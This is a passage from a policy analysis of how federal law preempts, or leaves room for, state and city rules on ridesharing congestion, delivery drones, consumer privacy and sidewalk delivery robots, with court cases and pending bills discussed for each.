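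Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, used the same data to measure ridesharing's effect on traffic. They estimated what traffic would have been like in 2016 without ridesharing by putting that year's population, jobs and road layout into the city's travel model. The model dated from 2010, when there were almost no ridesharing cars, so its predictions left out their effect. They then compared the predictions with recorded speeds on about 1,450 stretches of road, at up to five times of day. Traffic had slowed more than the model predicted, especially in the places and at the times when ridesharing was busiest.

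| Weekday change, 2010 to 2016 | Estimate without Uber and Lyft | Estimate with them |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | +7% | +13% |
| Hours of delay | +22% | +62% |
| Average speed | −4% | −13% |

By these estimates, ridesharing accounted for 64% of the added delay. It raised the total distance driven in 2016 by only about 5% but raised delay by a third, because the cars gathered on streets that were already crowded. Stops at the kerb added to the delay. On major roads, each pickup or drop-off disrupted the nearest lane for about 145 seconds, although a passenger needs only about a minute to get in or out. On average, each ridesharing car added to the traffic replaced only about a third of another vehicle.

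Uber's representatives argued that delivery vans or tourists, rather than ridesharing, might have caused the delay. Erhardt and colleagues calculated that the growth in tourism could have added at most 1% to trips within the city. They could not rule out an effect from online shopping, because they lacked data on delivery vehicles. But to explain the pattern, deliveries would have had to grow most on the same streets and at the same hours as ridesharing, so they seem unlikely to account for all of the delay. Some of the researchers worked for SFCTA, which had an interest in the question, but they published their data so that others could check the result. The finding may not apply to smaller or less dense cities.

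The delay mostly affected a few places. SFCTA later calculated that San Francisco had 500 times as many ridesharing trips per square mile as the rest of California, and that three of the state's 58 counties had nearly two-thirds of all trips. A state commission has less reason than San Francisco to prioritize the city's congestion, and a rural county council has no reason to object to a statewide rule that ignores that congestion.

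The commission eventually published the companies' annual reports, starting with those for 2020, but with heavy redactions. Lyft's public version contained only 36% of the required data and gave two totals for its completed trips that differed by 49.7 million. The reports also showed 1.3 million instances of a driver working more than 10 hours in a day, which can break state law, but SFCTA knew of no public enforcement action. San Francisco taxes ridesharing trips to raise money for transport, and SFCTA wanted the full reports partly to check whether the companies were paying the right amount of tax.

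In May 2025, San Francisco was still filing papers with the commission over a petition from Uber, according to a list kept by the city's transport agency, SFMTA. By then the dispute had spread to robotaxis, whose operators report to the same commission. SFCTA found that the public versions of the operators' reports were heavily redacted too.

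## How much can a city say about drones overhead?

Federal law leaves cities much less power over aircraft than over cars. It gives the federal government "exclusive sovereignty" over the country's airspace and requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to prevent collisions, protect people on the ground and see that aircraft use the airspace efficiently. Drones of any size count as aircraft under this law.

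The case for a single rule is also stronger in the air, because two aircraft that meet have to follow the same convention about which one gives way. If one town made drones yield to helicopters and the next made helicopters yield to drones, a pilot who was slightly wrong about the boundary could cause a collision. F, the cost of each extra rule in the three-city example, would be very large for right-of-way rules.

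Noise is a harder case, because it mostly bothers people who live near the airport. Burbank, California, barred jets from taking off between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. at the Hollywood-Burbank Airport, which the aircraft maker Lockheed owned. The curfew stopped only one regular flight, an 11:30 departure for San Diego on Sunday nights. The U.S. Supreme Court still struck it down in *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), holding that the FAA, together with the EPA, had "full control over aircraft noise". The majority feared that if many cities copied Burbank, the FAA would lose the flexibility it needs to manage traffic nationwide. The vote was five to four. According to Gordon (1986), Justice Rehnquist argued for the dissenters that the federal statutes had not displaced the states' ordinary police power.

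The Court did not decide what a city could do as an airport owner. Cities that own airports have since been able to set some noise rules, though Congress narrowed that power in 1990.

The *Burbank* majority's worry about traffic does not fit delivery drones well. A drone flies a few miles and returns to the same building, so grounding it at night delays nobody in another city. Holland & Knight's *Local Drone Law Struck Down by Federal Preemption* reports that policymakers doubt whether a system built for planes that use airports and fly above 500 feet suits drones that take off from almost anywhere and stay below 400 feet. A court would probably still strike down a city's drone curfew, because *Burbank* also rested on federal control of aircraft noise.

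### Where the ground begins

The law still doesn't settle how high a landowner's rights extend. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), military planes flew 83 feet above a North Carolina chicken farm and frightened many of the birds to death. The Supreme Court rejected the old idea that a landowner owns the sky without limit, but held that the owner controls the "immediate reaches" of the air above the land and that the government had to pay for the flights. Few planes fly that low except near runways, so the exact height seldom mattered until drones arrived.

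The FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023) sets out the federal government's view. States and cities may not regulate aviation safety or the efficient use of airspace. They generally may regulate other matters, even with laws aimed at aircraft, as long as those laws do not conflict with the FAA's. This leaves most zoning, trespass, privacy and police matters to them. A city can decide whether a drone depot belongs in a residential district, and a state can punish someone who uses a drone to film through a bedroom window. The FAA's 2015 guidance, which the fact sheet replaced, gave the example of a state requiring police to get a warrant before using a drone for surveillance.

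The new version of the fact sheet also allows for some state and local authority in the air just above the ground, which pleasantly surprised a commentator in State Aviation Journal. But the fact sheet is only guidance, and courts do not have to follow it.

A law's purpose may therefore affect whether it survives preemption. If a council requires drones to stay at least 100 feet above a park to prevent crashes, it is regulating aviation safety. If the council's aim is to protect privacy, it has a better argument that the law should stand, much as California could delay nuclear plants for economic reasons. But the limit restricts drone companies in the same way whatever its purpose, so a judge could still find that it conflicts with federal rules.

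### Newton's four rules

Newton, Massachusetts, passed a drone ordinance in December 2016. Michael Singer, a resident with an FAA drone pilot's certificate, sued over four of its provisions. The federal district court in Massachusetts struck down all four in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017).

Newton's ordinance required drone owners to register with the city. The FAA already ran a national register and had made clear that it intended to be the only registration authority, so Newton could not add its own.

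Two other provisions banned flights below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission, and flights at any height over city land without the city's. The court objected that the provision on city land had no altitude limit, so it reached into airspace that the FAA plainly controls. Together, the two provisions left operators nowhere to fly in Newton without someone's consent, because the FAA generally requires small drones to stay under 400 feet. The judge wrote that this "essentially constitutes a wholesale ban on drone use", according to UAS Vision's *Federal Judge Strikes Down City Drone Ordinance on Preemption Grounds*.

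The last provision barred operators from flying a drone beyond their own sight. The FAA's rules did too, but unlike Newton's, they let operators apply for a waiver. According to the law firm Steptoe, the court found a conflict because Newton had limited the methods of flying more than the FAA had. The federal rule was therefore a ceiling as well as a floor, since a city could not be stricter even by omitting the waiver.

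Other parts of the ordinance stayed in force, including bans on interfering with crewed aircraft and on using drones for surveillance, Dorsey & Whitney (2017) noted. Singer had not challenged them, so the court did not decide whether they were valid. The court said Newton could redraft the parts it had struck down. The city appealed but later asked the appeals court to dismiss the case, according to Rupprecht Law.

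*Singer* is one trial judge's decision, and its reach is limited. As the Daily Journal pointed out, the judge found conflicts with particular FAA rules and declined to hold that federal law occupies the whole field. He also did not say how close to the ground federal airspace begins. A rule against launching drones from city parks would have had a better chance than any of the four provisions at issue, because it governs the use of the city's own land.

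### The Texas photography law

Texas's 2013 drone law has survived a court challenge. Texas A&M AgriLife's *US Court of Appeals Upholds Texas Drone Privacy Law* (2023) divides it into surveillance provisions, which restrict taking images of people and private property, and no-fly provisions, which restrict low flights over places such as prisons and refineries. Violators can face criminal charges and lawsuits.

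Press photographers and a reporter challenged the Texas law, arguing, among other things, that federal law leaves states no room to regulate drones. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, disagreed in *National Press v. McCraw* (2023). It reasoned that federal law expressly allows for other governments to regulate drones too, especially to protect privacy and critical infrastructure. The court replaced that opinion with a new one in January 2024, but the Texas law still stands.

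The two cases can be reconciled. Newton's rules covered the whole city and contradicted particular federal rules. The Texas no-fly provisions cover a list of sensitive sites, and the photographers argued broadly that states could not act at all. But a Texas limit on flying low over a refinery still controls where drones may go, which is hard to separate from the FAA's job. In *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments*, the law firm Wiley said the court had misread the FAA's fact sheet and that other states might copy Texas.

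In 2016 Congress told the FAA to set up a process for restricting drones over sensitive sites, and the agency took about ten years to propose one. In the meantime, 25 states wrote their own laws, DroneXL (2026) reported. The FAA's proposal does not address what happens to those laws. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, asked the agency to state that federal law preempts state limits on overflight, since many carry criminal penalties. If the final rule doesn't settle the question, companies will have to challenge the laws state by state.

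### Flights beyond the operator's sight

A delivery company can't make much money if an employee has to watch every drone. The FAA currently approves flights beyond the operator's sight case by case, and a company must repeat the process for each new location. On 7 August 2025 the agency published a proposed rule, known as Part 108, to make these flights routine. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including cargo, and flying no higher than 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*).

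The rule missed a deadline of 1 February 2026 set by an executive order, and DroneXL (2026) blames the delay on a dispute about which aircraft must give way. The proposal would make some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position yield to drones, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the White House had been reviewing the final version since 10 July and that the FAA's deadline under a 2024 statute was 7 December. The final text was not yet public.

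In its summary of the proposal, the U.S. Department of Transportation promises companies a "predictable and clear pathway" but does not mention state or local law. SkyTrade, which sells services for low-altitude airspace, expects regular delivery routes over residential neighbourhoods whether or not local governments are ready. Even if the final rule contains no preemption clause, it will probably weaken cities' position. Newton lost partly because its ban conflicted with a waiver that an operator might get, and a city that banned a type of flight the FAA had generally approved would have a weaker case than Newton did.

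Zoning is less exposed to preemption. The proposal would require companies to register takeoff and landing sites in advance and control access to them, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. A company could meet those requirements and still need the city's permission to use a building as a depot, just as a restaurant needs both a health permit and the right zoning.

### Bills to give cities the lowest airspace

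Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, has tried to settle the question of height by statute. The U.S. Senate's *Drone Integration and Zoning Act* (2025) would require the FAA to revise its definition of navigable airspace and would preserve state, local and tribal authority over drones. A 2021 version had a section preserving local zoning power and would have let states and cities set reasonable limits on the time, manner and place of drone flights below 200 feet, including limits to reduce noise. Like the self-driving bills, the current bill will lapse in January if Congress does not pass it first.

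A dividing line at 200 feet would match the harm fairly well, since drones are most annoying when they take off, land or drop a package. But every delivery ends below 200 feet, so a company that served ten suburbs from one depot might have to follow ten sets of rules about hours and noise, even though one federal rule would cover its flights over all ten above that height.

Lee's bill also would not protect cities from preemption by their own states. Since 2017, Texas has barred its cities from regulating drone flights, with narrow exceptions for special events, the city's own drones and, if the FAA approves, the city's own facilities. Florida also reserves drone regulation to the state, but it lets cities enforce laws on nuisance, voyeurism and reckless behaviour that are not written specifically for drones. A Florida city could therefore use an ordinary nuisance law against a drone operator,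 although if the nuisance is noise, the operator would argue that *Burbank* bars this.

| What a city might want | Under federal law | In Texas |
|---|---|---|
| A night curfew on delivery flights | Probably preempted, under *Burbank* | Barred |
| A minimum height over houses | Probably preempted, at least if the aim is safety | Barred |
| No drone depots next to houses | Probably allowed, as zoning | Probably allowed |
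| A penalty for filming into homes | Allowed | State law covers it; a city's own drone rule is barred |

### College Station

In late 2022, Amazon began delivering small packages by drone in College Station, a Texas university town of about 125,000 people, before the city had any way to control the drones. They weighed about 80 pounds, largely flew themselves, and operated from a depot close to houses. Mark Smith, a retired civil engineer who lived about 800 feet from the flight path, compared the noise to a neighbour using a leaf blower all day, according to *Noise Complaints Ground Amazon’s Delivery Drones in Texas*, a UAS Vision reprint of a *WIRED* article. Another resident told CNBC that it sounded like "a giant hive of bees", Fortune (2024) reported.

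In May 2024 Amazon asked the FAA for permission to increase its flights from 200 to 469 a day. A drone might then have passed Smith's house every 58 seconds for 15 hours a day. Residents appealed to the city, but Texas law prevented the council from capping the flights or limiting their hours.

Instead the mayor, John Nichols, wrote to the FAA on 11 July. In his letter, published by the City of College Station (2024), he welcomed Amazon and supported its plan for a new drone that was 40% quieter. He asked the agency to delay the extra flights and longer hours until Amazon had done more about the noise. He also warned that the expansion might go beyond the limited, neighbourhood-friendly business that the site's zoning was meant to allow.

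The city's noise ordinance would not have helped either. Amazon said that College Station officials had tested the drones and found them within the city's limits. Such limits usually cap loudness, but residents were complaining at least as much about how often they heard the drones.

The FAA received about 150 comments against the expansion. It had reviewed 21 planned drone services over four years, and none of the others had drawn more than three critical comments. It rejected some of College Station's complaints and considered others outside its responsibility. The FAA's *Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2024) cleared the expansion in September.

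By then Amazon had already made two concessions that no law required. The local radio station WTAW reported that at a meeting in late July, company representatives told homeowners that the site would handle no more than four drone operations an hour from then on, and that Amazon would not renew its lease when it expired in September 2025. Four operations an hour would total 60 over a 15-hour day, compared with the 200 flights Amazon was already allowed. Amazon made its last delivery in the city in August 2025.

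The complaints probably explain the cap and the lease decision, but they don't explain as well why Amazon left the city. FLYING's *Amazon Ends Drone Delivery in Texas City* reports that the city helped look for another site but, in the mayor's words, Amazon chose "to move on to the next phase". The company was also starting to fly drones from its existing warehouses instead of separate depots.

College Station's residents were unusually well placed to win concessions from Amazon, with organised homeowners' associations, a supportive council and national press coverage behind them. One council member had suggested in an email that the city "quietly secure some assurances" from the company. Austin's school district also had publicity and good evidence, but Waymo turned it down. A neighbourhood with less of any of these advantages would have had to rely on the FAA, which approved Amazon's expansion.

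The outcome also had drawbacks for other people. One neighbour who could hear the drones from her front yard thought the complaints were overblown and asked how people had reacted to the first lawnmowers. A local estate agent, whose house was just outside the delivery area, would have liked to use the service. A rule requiring a minimum distance between depots and houses might have suited them and Smith, since Wing, a drone company owned by Alphabet, had made many more deliveries than Amazon, mostly from commercial areas.

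The mayor's letter and the residents' comments reached the FAA because it was reviewing the College Station site specifically. In December 2025 the agency published a draft environmental assessment of drone delivery nationwide. An agency can rely on a nationwide assessment when it later approves individual sites, which may leave less room for objections about a particular neighbourhood. The California Attorney General's office (2026) reports that several state attorneys general and Harris County, Texas, submitted joint comments in January 2026. Two of the states had already asked for more time because the 30-day comment period ran through the holidays.

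The same dispute then broke out in Richardson, a Dallas suburb with a large Amazon warehouse. In September 2026, residents were protesting against constant noise, low flights and the lack of any regulator willing to step in (Rowe, 2026, *Richardson residents protest loud, low-flying Amazon delivery drones*). Amazon had switched to its quieter model by then, but one resident compared the sound to a beehive (Schlosser, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone noise sparks resident revolt in Texas*).

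Rice (2026) noted in *Amazon drone delivery could soon come to more Texans* that Richardson was one of the first communities to approve drone deliveries. Once a depot is open, Texas law stops the council from limiting its flights. If the courts accepted a one-year depot permit as zoning and not as a rule about flights, a council could decide again after people had heard the drones.

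## What have floors and ceilings done in privacy law?

Congress has never passed a general privacy law for businesses. It has passed separate laws for medical records, banks, credit reports, marketing emails and children's websites, each with its own rule about state law. Banks have worked under a floor and a ceiling at the same time for more than 20 years, so privacy allows a closer comparison of the two designs than cars or drones do.

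### Five federal laws

| Federal law | Operative words | What happens to a stricter state law |
|---|---|---|
| Health privacy rule, under a 1996 statute known as HIPAA | Spares a state law that is "more stringent" | Survives |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (1999), on financial companies | Displaces only "inconsistent" state laws | Survives |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970, ceilings added in 1996) | "No requirement or prohibition may be imposed under the laws of any State" on listed subjects | Preempted on those subjects |
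| CAN-SPAM Act (2003), on marketing email | Supersedes state laws on commercial email, except those against "falsity or deception" | Preempted unless it targets deception |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998) | Bars state liability that is "inconsistent with the treatment" of the same conduct under the act | Not fully settled |

The financial privacy statute and the children's statute both use the word "inconsistent", with different results. The financial privacy statute displaces state law only where the two are inconsistent (U.S. Code, *Relation to State laws*). Pepper, Ross and Diamond (2023) explain in *Relationship of GLBA to State Privacy, Data Breach, and Insurance Laws* that a state law giving people greater protection does not count as inconsistent, which makes the statute a floor.

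The children's statute has no such definition. It requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect data from a child under 13. In *Jones v. Google*, families alleged that Google had tracked children on YouTube for targeted advertising. They sued under several states' laws because the federal act gives families no right to sue. A trial judge dismissed the case as preempted, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it. Its final opinion, in 2023, held that a state law forbidding the same conduct as the federal act is not inconsistent with it. So states can at least add damages to a federal rule. The case did not settle whether a state may go further, for instance by banning targeted advertising to children whose parents have agreed.

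The CAN-SPAM Act, the federal spam statute, is a ceiling with one exception, for state laws against deception. In September 2003 California passed a law requiring companies to get people's consent before emailing them advertisements. Congress passed CAN-SPAM that December, allowing companies to send marketing email until the recipient tells them to stop. Both laws were due to take effect on 1 January 2004, but California's consent rule never did. Courts have also read the exception narrowly. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected an Oklahoma company's claims over emailed cruise offers with inaccurate sender information, because it thought Congress had meant to spare state laws against real deception, not laws against minor errors.

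### When is a state law "more stringent"?

The health privacy rule has the most detailed floor of the five. A hospital in a state with its own medical privacy law may have to answer three questions, using the definitions in *Preemption of State Law* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

The hospital first asks whether the state law is "contrary" to the federal rule, meaning that nobody could obey both or that the state law obstructs the federal rule's purposes. If it is not contrary, both apply. If it is, the hospital asks whether the state law relates to the privacy of health information and is more stringent than the federal rule. A state law is more stringent if, for example, it restricts a disclosure that the federal rule allows, gives patients greater access to their own records, or narrows the permission a patient has to sign.

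The federal rule lets one doctor send a patient's records to another for treatment without asking the patient. If a state forbids anyone to pass on HIV test results without written consent, a hospital can obey both laws by getting consent, so the state law probably isn't contrary to the federal rule. Even if a court found the state law to be an obstacle, perhaps because waiting for consent delays treatment, the state law would still prevail because it restricts a disclosure that the federal rule permits. The federal health department, HHS, reaches the same conclusion about more stringent state laws on HIV patient information.

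If another state let hospitals tell employers about a patient's HIV status, a hospital could obey both state and federal law by staying silent. The state's permission would be no defence if the hospital broke the federal rule.

"Stricter" can mean two things in medical privacy law, because patients want their records kept from other people but open to themselves. A state law that stopped a hospital from showing patients their own files would restrict a disclosure, but the definition expressly excludes such laws from counting as stricter. The drafters of a floor for robotaxis would sometimes face the same difficulty, since a rule that cars must pull over at the first sign of trouble is stricter about crashes but may get in the way of fire engines.

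HHS does not decide which state laws are more stringent. On an archived page from 2008, it explains that a ruling is unnecessary because the exception for such laws already exists. Hospitals' lawyers therefore make the first judgement, and courts can correct it if someone sues. HHS does decide on another type of exception, in which a governor asks it to exempt a contrary state law from preemption because the law is needed, for example, to prevent fraud or serve a compelling public health need.

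### One California law under a floor and a ceiling

California's financial privacy law took effect in July 2004. The federal statute lets a bank share customers' data with unrelated companies unless the customer objects, but California requires the bank to get the customer's consent first. California also lets customers stop a bank from sharing data with its affiliates (companies under the same ownership).

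The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act allowed all of this, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately bars states from regulating exchanges of information between affiliates. Bankers sued, and in 2005 the Ninth Circuit held that the credit reporting act preempted the affiliate rule for the kind of information that goes into credit reports. In 2008 the court let the rest of the rule stand. The rulings did not affect the consent rule for unrelated companies, where federal law set only a floor.

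The credit reporting act combines a floor with ceilings. The U.S. Code (2011) leaves state law on consumer information in force unless it is inconsistent with the federal act, then lists subjects on which states may impose no rules of their own. One is prescreening, in which a credit bureau sells lenders a list of people who meet their criteria. A 2025 rule in the Federal Register by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that interprets the act, describes the list of subjects as an attempt to avoid a patchwork of conflicting regulations.

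There is a good case for uniformity in credit reports. A lender in Ohio has to be able to read a report on a borrower from New York, and reports that left out different things in different states would be harder to compare. Glicksman and Levy's argument for uniform products fits credit reports better than most services.

A mistake can also last a long time under a ceiling, as it did with prescreening. Credit bureaus used prescreening to sell the names of people who had just applied for a mortgage, and rival lenders then flooded those people with calls. In 2009 a federal appeals court threw out a New York mortgage company's state-law claims against the credit bureau Equifax over these sales, because prescreening is on the list of preempted subjects. Congress restricted the sales in the Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act, signed in September 2025, 29 years after it barred states from regulating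 prescreening.

It is also unclear how much the list covers. One entry concerns information contained in credit reports. In 2022 the bureau read it narrowly, which left states free to keep medical debts off reports, and that year a federal appeals court also took a narrow view in a case about Maine's law. The bureau's 2025 rule replaced that reading with a much broader one. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disputes the broader reading in *What CFPB’s Recent FCRA Preemption Guidance Gets Wrong*, which distinguishes the act's weak general clause from its stronger list. Courts need not follow the bureau, but a state legislator drafting a medical-debt bill now has to expect a lawsuit.

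### What states did where they had room

People stuck behind a robotaxi know it is blocking the street, but customers and governments usually don't know when a thief copies a company's customer files. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about such breaches, and it took effect in July 2003.

The law's effect became clear in February 2005, after criminals had bought people's records from the data broker ChoicePoint. The company first notified about 35,000 Californians, as the state required. After officials in other states asked about their own residents, it notified more than 100,000 people in those states. Most states soon had breach laws, and by 2018 all of them did.

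Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared identity thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in each state before and after it adopted a data breach disclosure law, using data from 2002 to 2009. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by a modest 6.1%. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect. Many victims never report a theft or learn how the thief got their details. Also, a national company that had to notify customers in one state often notified everyone, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

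This comparison was possible only because states passed notice laws at different times. If Congress had imposed one notice rule nationwide in 2003, there would have been no states without a law to compare with the others.

Illinois went furthest on biometric data. Its 2008 law requires a company to get written consent before it collects a fingerprint or a scan of someone's face, and it lets people sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that people can sue without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook then paid $650 million to settle a suit over software that recognised faces in users' photographs, and Google paid $100 million in a similar case. In 2021 Facebook shut down the system worldwide and said it would delete more than a billion people's face data, citing uncertainty about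 regulation among its reasons. The Illinois law may therefore have changed the product for people whose own legislators had never considered the issue.

Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but left enforcement to its attorney general, who did not bring a case until 2022. Meta, Facebook's parent, settled that case in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than the Illinois lawsuits produced.

The Illinois law also went too far. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that a company breaks the law every time it scans an employee's finger without consent. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that its liability could exceed $17 billion. In August 2024, about 18 months after the ruling, the legislature limited each person to a single recovery. The companies facing these claims had a strong incentive to press for a change, as the theory of who corrects an overly strict rule would predict.

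California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 was the first general state privacy law. It lets people see and delete the data a business holds on them, and stop the business from selling it. In 2020 California's voters strengthened the law with a ballot measure. The measure in effect set a floor for the state legislature, which can amend the law only in ways that further its privacy purposes.

The same act is a ceiling for cities. It declares the subject a matter of statewide concern and preempts all city and county laws on businesses' collection and sale of personal information. California's leaders have since fought in Washington against a federal law that would preempt the state's own rules in the same way. Two differences between cities and states help reconcile these positions. A business can rarely tell which city a website visitor lives in, and a state has more staff to investigate what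 the business does with the data. The first difference is limited, though, because a business often can't tell which state the visitor lives in either.

### Schwartz and Bellia

Two law professors debated the question in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2009. In *Preemption and Privacy*, Paul Schwartz observed that companies that had once opposed privacy statutes now wanted a national one. He thought Congress would be making a mistake if it passed a single general law that displaced state laws. Such a law would end the states' experiments, and it would be hard to update because Congress seldom returns to a subject. Schwartz was more favourable to federal laws for particular sectors, and accepted that consolidating state rules into a federal one sometimes helps.

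Patricia Bellia, in *Federalization in Information Privacy Law*, replied that this gave the states too much credit. She argued that federal law had led in several areas. Congress regulated wiretapping in 1968 and credit reports in 1970, before most states had done much about either. She also argued that the debate about preemption should not obscure how much the states had built on federal law.

Events since 2009 mostly support Schwartz's view of which level of government leads. Congress has not passed a general privacy law, while 22 states have. But those states have experimented less than the number suggests. Kerry (2026), a former Commerce Department official, notes in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* that all of them except California have followed the structure of the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington State never passed. State laws vary more on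 narrower subjects, such as breaches, biometrics and data brokers, and a broad federal ceiling would put these narrower laws most at risk.

### The bills of 2022 and 2024

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closest to passing. A House committee approved it 53 to 2 on 20 July 2022. The bill would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed to provide a product or for a list of other permitted uses. It would also have banned discriminatory uses of data and given people a limited right to sue. In exchange, it would have preempted state laws "covered by" its provisions, with many exceptions, including breach-notice laws and Illinois's biometric law.

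Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker and a Californian, never brought the bill to a vote. Kerry reports that she gave way to California leaders who objected to losing parts of their own law, though he had spoken to influential California representatives who would have voted for the bill. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was also willing to accept preemption if the federal protections were at least as strong as his state's.

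The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 offered a similar trade. Republicans objected to its civil rights section, and when the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, dropped the section, Democrats and civil rights groups withdrew their support. Senator Ted Cruz opposed the right to sue, and House Republican leaders reportedly would not take the bill up. It collapsed before a committee vote scheduled for 27 June, and this time preemption was only one of several reasons.

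### The SECURE Data Act

House Republicans wrote the next bill without Democrats and introduced it in April 2026. It would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, and it would require consent for sensitive data. Companies could still collect any data reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose in their privacy policies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* places it close to the narrower state laws, such as Kentucky's and Utah's, and finds it consistently narrower than California's.

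As introduced in the U.S. Congress, the bill's section on state law is a single sentence with no list of exceptions. It would bar states and their political subdivisions, which include cities, from enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". The trucking statute that preempted Maine's tobacco rule used a similar phrase. A law can relate to a provision without conflicting with it or even covering the same conduct, so the phrase is broader than "covered by" in the 2022 bill.

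Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, told a hearing on 3 June that the bill would invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, breach notices and children's online safety, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). He argued that it would also end a California service that lets people delete their data from every registered data broker with one request. The Future of Privacy Forum's list of affected laws includes the broker laws, the Illinois biometric law and Washington State's health data law, but not breach notice laws. The forum adds that companies would have to challenge each law in court, and that parts of California's act might survive because they cover employees' data, which the bill exempts.

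The bill would put a ceiling on state protections for biometric data while providing little protection itself. Its definition of biometric data excludes photographs and any data generated from them, so it would leave out the data used in face recognition that works from photographs, as Facebook's did. A company using such a system would face only the bill's rules for ordinary personal data, which don't require consent, and Illinois might no longer be able to require it. The people whose faces it scanned could not sue under the bill. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, and they would have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation before bringing a case.

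The bill would also treat health data differently depending on who holds it. It exempts hospitals and insurers that the health privacy rule covers, so that rule could remain a floor, and stricter state laws on their records would have a good chance of surviving. A period-tracking app is usually outside that rule, so the bill could be a ceiling that preempts state laws protecting its users, even when a doctor's files contain the same information.

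Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, argued at the hearing that Americans' protection now depends on which state they live in, which confuses businesses and leaves people in states without a law unprotected. A floor would protect those people just as well, so a ceiling would be needed only to reduce the confusion, and how much that confusion costs is disputed. Hawaii's consumer protection office objected that a federal ceiling would stop the state legislature from responding to new technologies, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026).

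The bill was still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). There was no general federal privacy law as of October, according to Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026). The bill will lapse in early January, along with the self-driving bills, unless Congress passes it first. Kerry speculated in April that an election defeat might push Republicans to compromise before they lost control, but noted that similar incentives had not worked in 2022 or 2024.

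### Do companies ask for a ceiling once states have acted?

Consumer advocates have long claimed that the federal government responds to active states by making federal law the ceiling. PIRG's *Tying the Hands of States* argued in 2004 that this was increasingly common. The timing in privacy law mostly fits that claim.

| What states did | What followed in Congress | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California passed its financial privacy law in August 2003 | Congress made the credit reporting ceilings permanent in December 2003 | Ceiling |
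| California required consent for marketing email in September 2003 | The CAN-SPAM Act, December 2003 | Ceiling, except for deception |
| All 50 states passed breach-notice laws, 2002 to 2018 | Repeated bills for a single national rule | No law |
| California, then 21 other states, passed general privacy laws from 2018 | The bills of 2022, 2024 and 2026 | No law so far |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The credit reporting ceilings were due to expire on 1 January 2004, so Congress had to decide by then whether to renew them, whatever California did. In February 2003, six months before California's law passed, the Congressional Research Service (2003) described large national companies' concern that states would begin to pass inconsistent rules once the ceilings lapsed. These companies wanted to stop state laws that did not yet exist, so it would be more accurate to say that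 companies ask for a ceiling when they expect states to act.

Health privacy doesn't fit the pattern. Many states had medical privacy laws before 1996, and Congress still chose a floor.

It is harder to tell whether the companies object to having many rules or to having strict ones. Ashli Watts, head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, testified in June that small businesses were struggling with differing state requirements and that the bill's model was "proven" (IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026)). PYMNTS, citing Politico, reported that the draft closely followed Kentucky's own statute. The bill would therefore give companies in both Kentucky and California uniform rules, but it would hardly change a Kentucky firm's duties at home, while a California company's duties would become lighter.

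The 2022 and 2024 bills help a little to separate the two motives, because they combined a national rule with stronger duties. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank sympathetic to technology companies, compares them with the new bill in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026). It objects that their exceptions undermined the purpose of preemption, which is a complaint about rules varying between states. But it also objects that the bills included limited rights to sue, which would have been the same in every state. So uniformity alone was not enough for at least one prominent supporter of preemption.

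Companies have also fared well under state privacy laws without help from Congress. No state's general privacy law lets people sue under it, except California's, which allows suits over data breaches.

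## What have cities done about other AI systems in their streets and markets?

Cities have little role in privacy law, partly because a business can rarely tell which city a website visitor lives in. Delivery robots, rented flats and job openings are easier to locate, and cities have tried to regulate the software behind all three. Their weakest results came in hiring, where New York City had its own law and the state legislature did not block it.

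### Delivery robots

A delivery robot is a wheeled box that carries food or groceries along the sidewalk while a person monitors it remotely. The ones in Jersey City, New Jersey, weigh up to 55 pounds and move at up to five miles an hour, according to the NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center. People there worry mainly about safety and accessibility. The center photographed a robot stopped at a crosswalk because an illegally parked car was blocking the kerb ramp. The car would also have blocked a wheelchair user, and the robot would have been another obstacle.

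A city can learn most of what it needs to know about sidewalk robots by sending someone to look. Its staff know which sidewalks are narrow and when schools let out, and a company can keep its robots off a street by changing a map. Rules about where and when robots run therefore resemble Oates's drinking water case, because the harm is local and each extra rule costs companies little. Limits on weight and speed fit that case less well, because a manufacturer would rather build one model for every city.

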